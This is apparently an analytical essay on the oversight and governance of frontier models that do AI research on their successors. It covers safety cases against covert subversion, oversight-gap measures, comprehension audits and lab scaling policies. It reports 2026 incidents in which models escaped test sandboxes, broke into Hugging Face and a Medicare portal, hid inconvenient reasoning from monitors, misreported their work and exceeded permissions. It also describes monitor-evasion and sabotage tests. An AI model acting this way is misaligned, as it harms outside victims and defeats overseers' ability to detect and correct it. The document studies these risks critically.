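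Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will examine, about whether models could covertly work against their developers. These claims would work well as sub-claims in a safety case for a model that trains its successor. The table adds two claims about the successor itself and suggests the evidence each claim would need.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it would need | How it could still be false |
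|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Records of what training rewarded, including data and grades from earlier models, with human checks of a random sample | Earlier models and human checkers missed the same faults |
| Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion | Outside tests of the exact version that will do the research, in settings that closely resemble real work | The model recognised the tests, or the real work offers opportunities nobody tested |
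| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Complete logs of its research, including work in groups of agents | The monitors missed the attempts |
| Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion | Deliberate sabotage by testers, with a count of how much the monitors and reviewers catch | Real sabotage is subtler, or the model stops writing its reasoning down |
| The model's work passes no serious flaw to the successor | A record of all its contributions, and a comparison model trained without them | A small comparison model does not show what happens at full size |
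| People can stop the successor's training and undo the damage | Timed drills in which staff halt a run and rebuild from an earlier version | Too much of the successor depends on the suspect work to separate it out |

The evidence for the fifth sub-claim would be the most expensive, because a full-sized comparison would require a second frontier training run. A company would probably settle for smaller comparisons. The evidence may also be hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge.

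Mowshowitz is unsure whether OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thinks a company that fully followed them would be far ahead of current practice. That seems right. A company making a safety case has to write down what it is relying on, so a critic can challenge a particular step.

### A correct conclusion with inadequate support

In May 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, after seeing some non-public material. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its argument relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model.

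METR thought the survey was weak evidence of the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative in its summary of the results. A single answer can matter in a small survey, and an outside reader with access to the data can catch this kind of mistake.

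A more important problem was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. A model that cannot replace researchers might still help them reach dangerous capabilities before safeguards are ready. This criticism was apt, since the doubling that METR later found came while people still supplied most of the direction.

METR wrote that, based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. But it accepted that conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do the research required in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. METR recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and other measures to give earlier warning.

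The conclusion was therefore probably right, but Anthropic had not shown that it was. For an ordinary product, experience after release can provide the missing evidence fairly easily. But a model that does research is already shaping its successor while that evidence comes in. The lack of public reports is also weaker evidence about a model that only the company's staff use, since outsiders would have little chance to notice a problem.

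### The oversight gap

Every safety case for automated research assumes that people can still follow and correct the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose ways to measure whether that remains true. By oversight they mean both understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. They define the oversight gap as follows:

*oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved*

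A company may have the experts and monitoring tools for adequate oversight but skip a review to save time, so its capacity for oversight can exceed the oversight it achieves. Automation can change both, as well as how much oversight is needed. It frees researchers from routine work, so they could check more results, and agents leave far more detailed records than people do. But agents also produce more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot a mistake. Faster progress also raises the stakes of each decision, and researchers may use the time they save to make models more capable, which increases the need for oversight.

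Each Anthropic engineer's daily code has risen 45-fold, so an engineer who used to read every line and still spends the same time reading would now get through roughly 2 per cent. The unread 98 per cent matters less if most of the new code is routine or AI reviewers catch most of the errors, and more if it contains rare, serious errors that only a person would recognise.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, what permissions AI systems have, and how often they try to subvert the research. The measures are more useful in combination. For example, if AI were making more of the important decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work, the company would have good reason to worry.

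Needed and achieved oversight have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other is inexact. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking changes in the need for oversight instead of its absolute level. Their measures might show that the gap is growing, but not that it is small enough to be safe. Some of the evidence also arrives late. One measure is based on how much review each defect had received and how long it took to find, so it can be calculated only after defects are found. A company with poor oversight could therefore have an excellent record if its worst defects were never found.

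Chan and colleagues also propose a more direct test, in which a company instructs an AI to sabotage experiments and checks whether its production oversight systems catch the sabotage. The company can then estimate a detection rate without waiting for a real incident. The result applies only to the kinds of sabotage that testers thought to try, and it measures the monitoring system more than the understanding of the people who rely on it.

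### Testing whether people understand the work

People may already be losing that understanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. It also cites a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at debugging, and on average they did not save a significant amount of time.

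Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same trend in open-source AI projects, where reviews are public. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier rate for contributions with visible signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the drop in comments could partly reflect cleaner code and open-source projects differ from frontier companies.

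Their proposal is to test the people instead of the product. A comprehension audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors with long-term access to the company choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs.
2. They study the work and its history, then call in the people responsible at short notice.
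3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer.
4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, according to what the team understood when it approved the work.
5. After a fail, the company may not release or internally use anything that depends on the work until the team has repaired the gap in its knowledge. Repeated failures can suspend a whole unit's authority to release and force it to withdraw earlier releases.

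Someone on the team must be able to answer each important question, but no single person has to know everything. The team must deeply understand the design, the code and the research process, and know the results well. The auditors do not punish individuals, and teams can appeal. Unlike the oversight measures, the audit has a built-in consequence, so a company doesn't have to decide after the fact how bad a number must be before it acts.

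The number of audits needed depends on how common poor understanding is. If a fraction *f* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits all miss it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. At 5 per cent, it takes 90 audits, and at 1 per cent, 459. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognised only half, the first case would require 35 audits instead of 17. A small number of random audits can therefore reveal a general loss of understanding, but would probably miss a single badly understood change to a training method, even though that change could be the most important failure.

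An audit could also fail because a team crams for it, which is why the notice is short, or because auditors depend on the company's goodwill for access and go easy on it. A subtler danger is that people may learn a wrong explanation and sincerely believe it. If an AI wrote both the code and a mistaken summary that everyone learned it from, the team might answer fluently and pass, and auditors who had used AI to prepare might share the mistake.

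Nobody can fully explain why a large neural network behaves as it does, so Bodkin and colleagues require no more knowledge of a model's internals than the industry already has. This is the audit's most serious limit, because a team could understand every line of its training code, pass with distinction and still produce a misaligned successor. Bodkin and colleagues call the audits an early warning and a safety brake, and do not suggest that audits alone would make automated research safe.

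One could object that human understanding is the wrong thing to protect if AI reviewers become more reliable than people. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies should keep human oversight until there is a strong safety case for doing without it. Someone would have to understand that case well enough to judge it.

No company has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot at a frontier company, with reports and follow-up but no binding power to halt research or releases. The pilot could show whether auditors can tell real understanding from rehearsed answers, but not whether a company would accept a failing result when a new model was ready to use.

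## The decisions that come before public release

A company usually uses a new model internally well before anyone outside can try it. It makes at least six separate decisions about the model: whether to start a training run, give the model tools, let staff use it, let it work on its successor, offer it to the public as a service, and publish its weights. Most of these decisions come before public release. Few models go through all six steps, and some never reach a customer.

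### Six decisions

OpenAI distinguishes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment is too broad a category for a self-improving system, because it covers both an employee asking a model to summarise a meeting and many agents writing the code that will train the next model. The table separates these two uses.

| Decision | Who could suffer harm | Who outside the company knows | Whether the company can undo it |
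|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Few people, unless the model can act outside its sandbox | Almost nobody | Mostly, by stopping the run and deleting the model |
| Give the model tools | Anyone whose computers it can reach | Nobody, until the company or a victim notices something | It can remove the tools, but not reverse what the model did with them |
| Let staff use it | The company, its customers, and outsiders if someone misuses or steals the model | Few people, often only after an incident | It can withdraw access quickly, but cannot recover stolen weights |
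| Let it work on its successor | Everyone the successor later affects | Few people, since companies rarely announce it | Only by finding and redoing whatever the model influenced |
| Release it as a service | Users, and anyone they use it against | Everyone | It can close the service, but harm already done remains |
| Publish its weights | Anyone | Everyone | No |

The order of these decisions varies. A model that only produces text can do little harm during training, but companies now train agents by letting them act. Companies therefore often make the first two decisions at the same time, and a training run can affect people who don't know about it.

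Staff with access to an unreleased model could also misuse it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* says that researchers often evaluate "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards of the public product. A malicious employee could pass the weights of such a model to a foreign government or use it for a cyberattack. Internal models also have access to more systems. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's staff can give theirs access to the wider internet and the company's messages, code and infrastructure.

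A company that runs a model as a service can restrict it or shut it down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that only a small group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced hacking abilities. A company can't do either once it has published a model's weights. When OpenAI delayed an open model over safety concerns, it explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

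Outsiders mostly learn about the first four decisions when a company chooses to tell them. OpenAI told the White House in August that it would delay Astra, but a White House official called this voluntary in Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, but they can file those reports privately.

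### Why work on the successor is the critical step

Public release matters most for many of the harms people associate with chatbots, such as bad advice or help with a crime, because it brings in the most users. But the critical step for a self-improving system is internal use for research, which a company can begin without ever releasing the model.

In August, Anthropic disclosed a model that fits this pattern, an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called this normal practice because it trains many exploratory versions that it never means to sell, which is a fair description of how companies do research. But if any of Model 2's data or code went into training a later model, Model 2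 could affect the AI that the public uses without going through a release decision of its own.

This influence is also hard to remove. Bodkin and colleagues note that when a flaw in research work gets into a trained model, the company may not detect it, and has to retrain the model to correct it. They add that rules which apply only at public deployment do not address risks from automated research.

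Such a flaw need not look like an attack. Transformer describes how a capable model could alter some numbers, hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end. It considers deliberate malice less likely than a model trying too hard to follow its instructions and treating oversight as an obstacle. Researchers would struggle to notice because they don't know the right answer in advance. Reuters, quoted in the same article, found a disturbing sign of this in notes that a model used inside OpenAI had left, apparently for future versions of itself, about getting free of the company's constraints. The notes may have a more ordinary explanation, and there is no public evidence that they affected a later model.

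The decision to use a model for internal AI research is critical because it comes first and gets the least outside scrutiny. The danger grows with the model's influence over data, grading and design. Letting a model fix a button on an internal website is hardly a critical decision, even though the model is technically helping to build its successor. A later step could also do more damage. Publishing the weights of a model good enough to build its successor would be worse in one respect, because everyone who downloaded them could use the model for that purpose.

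### The record of 2026

Until this year, the risk that a model could harm outsiders before its release was largely theoretical. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. The models had none of the safeguards used in public versions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models also reached systems belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and a user's account on a third service.

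OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Even an excellent review before public release would never have covered it. OpenAI has since deactivated the model, Fortune (2026) reports.

The economic damage was small, as Dario Amodei accepts, but he argues that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by the head of a rival company, and the incident itself proves only that internal models can attack people who have no connection with the test.

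During an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. When the agent was refused some of the information, it persisted, and on 18 June it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It saw non-public material, including aggregate statistics and file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that three other government health-related websites may also have been affected.

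The delay in this case is more revealing than the damage. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and told the Australian agency 30 days later, on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, so for 84 days the people responsible for the portal did not know that they had anything to investigate.

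The day before it notified Australia, OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which proposed requiring companies to give prompt written notice when a model gets past another organisation's security during development or evaluation. The Medicare breach is a good argument for the proposal.

Anthropic also announced that its models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems without permission. Its disclosure and OpenAI's came about a week apart in the summer. Amodei describes Anthropic's incidents as similar but less severe. According to Fortune, both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. The companies used different methods but made the same basic mistake of assuming that their models would stay inside the test environments.

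OpenAI's longer pauses followed, and on 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability, and acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

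The August pause was partial. Smaller experiments continued under stricter controls, and safety research had priority for the new, more secure environments. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 20 September, the agent that queried a public chatbot got past the new restrictions, and OpenAI then paused training and evaluation until 1 October. Nobody has reported serious harm from this second escape, but it shows that a company can spend weeks strengthening its containment and wrongly believe it has done enough.

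All of this is strong evidence that harm can come before release, but weaker evidence for the claim about successors, because the incidents happened while companies were training and testing models, not while the models were doing research on the next generation. The incidents also came to light because the models affected something outside the company, and a bad contribution to a successor would have no victim to report it.

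### Whether internal use is easier to stop

One could reply that a company has far more control over a model kept on its own computers than over one that millions of people use. It can see everything the model does and turn it off without cutting off any customers.

OpenAI's recent record gives this reply some support. A central control system can now stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order. In the September escape, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the new monitors, the monitors raised the alarm about half an hour after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke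 into Hugging Face.

OpenAI also withdrew an unreleased model from its own staff after the model had, among other things, ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on a public website. The company built new monitoring and tested it on situations in which the model had misbehaved before. It found that the monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and judged all the missed cases to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried, without good reason, to get into other employees' computing resources. OpenAI then let staff use the model again.

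Mistakes made during internal use can also help developers improve later models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of trials when it ran without the public product's safeguards, while Astra, a later model, never attempted one.

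However, the replay used an incident that OpenAI already understood, and a new one may look different. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. The staff on duty had the power to stop the evaluation but decided that they did not need to, a judgement that seemed reasonable but turned out badly.

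OpenAI protected outsiders less carefully from its own use of its models than from its customers' use. In retrospective tests, the company found that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It has since extended its monitoring to most internal use, including all internal deployments with tools, so this gap may have largely closed.

As models do more of a company's research, withdrawing one slows the company down more. Transformer reports that OpenAI had raised the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI employee took it as a good sign for safety that the company had withdrawn a popular internal model "at expense to internal acceleration". It was a good sign, but OpenAI will lose more progress if it has to withdraw a model that does most of its research.

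The reply is weakest when the model has been helping to build its successor. Turning off a model in 35 seconds prevents further output, but leaves the code, data and conclusions it has already produced. If it has been helping for three months, the company has to decide how much of that work to discard. Good records make that easier. The reply works quite well for a visible accident, such as an agent attacking a website, but badly for a hidden flaw, because nobody has a reason to turn the model off.

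### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release decision in practice

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September, is the clearest recent example of a decision at the fifth step. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October.

In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra completed complex tasks better than GPT-6 Astra and was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a job is finished. But it was also less honest, less likely to ask permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The improvement and the fault may have been closely related, because an agent that gives up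 less easily is also less likely to stop and ask.

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it kept the pretrained base model it had built Astra from. It planned to train the base model further with reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, and to use it for future generations of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI also planned to investigate what had gone wrong.

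Whether reuse was wise depends on the result of that investigation. If reinforcement learning caused the dishonesty, going back to the base model removes the cause, and discarding months of pretraining would be wasteful. If the cause lies in the base model, later versions will start with the same tendency, and further training may teach them to hide it from the tests. OpenAI announced its plan before it knew the cause, though it can still change the plan.

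Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. That is probably right. An agent that misreports its work is a poor product, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel it. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before, which made it fairly easy to skip a version. We therefore cannot infer from this case what a company would do with a misaligned model that customers badly wanted.

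It also concerned only one of the six decisions. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), which implies a lower bar for at least some internal use. That may be reasonable, since staff expect an experimental model to have faults and the company can watch how they use it. OpenAI did require an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before wider use by staff. But the bar should arguably be higher for research on a successor than for public release, because if a model gives a researcher a false account of its work, the mistake may end up in the next model, while a customer may lose only an afternoon's work.

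### Keeping the strongest models inside

Two months later, staff at both companies were debating whether their strongest models could ever be safe for the public, a larger question than whether to hold back one update. Mills (2026) reported that many employees doubted they could, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions.

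Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two main worries. The first is that reinforcement learning can encourage reward hacking, including finding ways around safeguards. The second is that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, and the most advanced give explanations that seem designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes a researcher who told Axios that if companies go on to make models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

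Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how many employees hold these views, and people with strong fears are more likely to speak to a reporter. But these sources have seen models that outsiders have not, and their account fits what OpenAI has published about its models, including GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty.

Some staff think the problems can be fixed, and others want training to stop. Intermediate proposals would keep the strongest models for internal use or offer them only for limited purposes such as business, science and mathematics. *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has formally decided to stop developing or releasing new models. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

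Keeping a model internal has advantages. Criminals cannot rent it, and the company can confine it to carefully chosen work. The public can still benefit from some of the results. Daily Sabah reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with an unreleased version of Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Other people can check a published proof without access to the model that helped find it.

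An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may delay its work or its releases even if it loses money as a result. The incidents of 2026 support the point about internal models, since the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack was the kind of model that an internal-only policy would produce.

Whether a model is safer kept inside the company seems to depend mainly on what it does there. A model that proves theorems in a sealed environment, and whose proofs a computer can check, is probably safer there than on public sale. A model that writes training code and generates data for its successor is still involved in the critical step of building the next model. In that case, an internal-only policy would remove the release review and the many outside users, either of which might have caught a fault. It could also make the company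 more tempted to use the model for research, because it would have fewer other ways to recover its costs. A company that considers a model too dangerous to release should therefore have to explain separately why the same model is safe enough to help build a more capable one.

The employees who want training to stop object to the first of the six decisions, the only one where a delay also postpones all the others. Anthropic took a small step of this kind when it delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

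## What developers decide for themselves

No regulator ordered Anthropic to delay that training run. AI companies in the United States still make most such decisions on their own, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes. Each of the leading companies has published a policy on when a model needs stronger safeguards. The company itself judges whether a model has reached that point, and it can rewrite the policy.

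### Three thresholds for self-improvement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets out two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

"Dramatically" means that the rate of progress has doubled. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have expected, and also at twice the fastest rate it has kept up over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

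Anthropic gives an example of what it means for progress to double. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much computing power, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so two such years are equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Progress has doubled if the company achieves that 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity doesn't count, because it need not double progress.

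Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways past its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

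Anthropic also has to publish reports on its progress, with at least one outside reviewer. Nothing on the list requires it to stop training. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further, and include companies making a strong argument that not even their own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

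OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. The sign of this would be either an agent with superhuman ability as a research scientist or a new generation of model produced in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

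Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar pair of thresholds. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
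| Main threshold | Models could replace all research staff, or AI has helped to double the pace of progress | Superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | Models could replace any team that works on improving AI |
| What the company must do | Carry out its security, monitoring and testing plans, and report on them | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Strengthen security, and review a safety case before external release or large-scale internal use |
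| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Google's own governance bodies |
| Allowance for rivals | Stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry |

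OpenAI has the strictest rule but applies it only at a very high level. Doubling the company's pace would not trigger it, since a model generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would still take ten. Anthropic's threshold is low enough to matter now, but the company can cross it and keep training. A speed-up of the size METR measured at Anthropic would therefore not force either company to halt, unless a model had also become a superhuman researcher.

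OpenAI's halt rule has been partly tested in cybersecurity, where the framework calls for the same response to a Critical model. The partial pause over Astra in August slowed the company, but its largest planned training run went ahead three weeks later. A halt can be quite short if it lasts only until the company has specified its own safeguards.

### How the companies have revised their rules

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some revisions only clarify the wording, but others remove promises.

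The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic promised to define the fourth level, including tests for detecting when a model was approaching it, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, but its policy had only broad capability thresholds for the fourth level and lacked the promised tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked.

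Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, made a much larger change by dropping a rule about when Anthropic would stop training. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop if AI reached a certain threshold, unless the company could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

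Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the old policy's two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed it. If a model did cross it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the most immediate risks of misalignment. Anthropic replaced the old policy just as this requirement was becoming likely to apply. The timing doesn't prove that this was the reason, and the argument about competitors is a serious one. But a safety rule is most useful when it is about to become hard to follow, and Anthropic replaced this one before it reached that point.

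People who had taken the old policy as a binding promise were upset. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic still broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make later agreements harder to trust. He credits the company for admitting the change openly, and in a companion post he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The defence seems right about what the text allowed, but if a company can withdraw a promise whenever its competitors don't share it, outsiders should probably have treated it as a plan from the start.

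Anthropic has also changed its definition of the threshold, most recently in July. It now says the threshold would not be crossed if AI progress stayed at a constant pace, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. This makes sense for a rule meant to detect the start of a runaway process, but it excludes the situation Cotra described, in which AI does more and more of the work just to keep progress steady. A company could then come to depend almost entirely on its models' research without meeting this part of the definition.

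OpenAI (2023) introduced its own framework in December of that year, and at first promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that by April 2025 OpenAI was willing to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said that if it made such an adjustment, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The announcement matters most because outsiders can check whether it happened. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI has been rewriting the framework again since August.

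### Who has the last word

Suppose a company has a new model that could do most of the research on its successor, and its staff want to start. At OpenAI, the framework gives the decision four stages:

1. Staff test the model and report on whether it has crossed a threshold and how good the safeguards are.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the reports. It can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections.
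3. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Its members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The committee is the only one of these bodies that doesn't answer to OpenAI's management. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. But a model that only does research may never be released, so this power might not apply to it. OpenAI now requires a safety review before staff can use a new model, but says only that the advisory group and the committee "may" become involved in its decisions. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements, covers models in external use, but covers internal use only in some cases, when a model might get around oversight.

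At Anthropic, staff assess the risk, draft a report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after deciding.

These reports appear only every three to six months. If Anthropic concludes that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The model could therefore work on its successor for a month before anyone outside the company read about it.

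The trust exists to protect Anthropic's public mission, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. It elects a majority of the board. It can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewer. Under the policy, the trust has to approve a decision to go ahead only when that decision depends largely on the argument that other companies' models already make the risk unavoidable, in which case the board must approve it too. This safeguard is valuable because companies in a race will find that argument very tempting. But Amodei and the officer can avoid this requirement if they conclude that the model's risk is acceptable on other grounds.

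When Anthropic went public in November, a single special share left its seven founders with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The share gives them no direct say over whether to train a model, because shareholders don't vote on that, but it protects them from investors who want faster growth and makes them very hard to remove. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

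The trust could therefore eventually replace Amodei through the directors it elects, but it would struggle to stop a model from being put to work next week. Fortune reported in October that the founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. After that the trust would matter much more, although shareholders might also be able to change its powers.

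### How Anthropic met its own threshold

A company's prospectus must warn investors about whatever might hurt the business. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of Anthropic's warnings about self-improvement and shows that they changed twice in just over two weeks.

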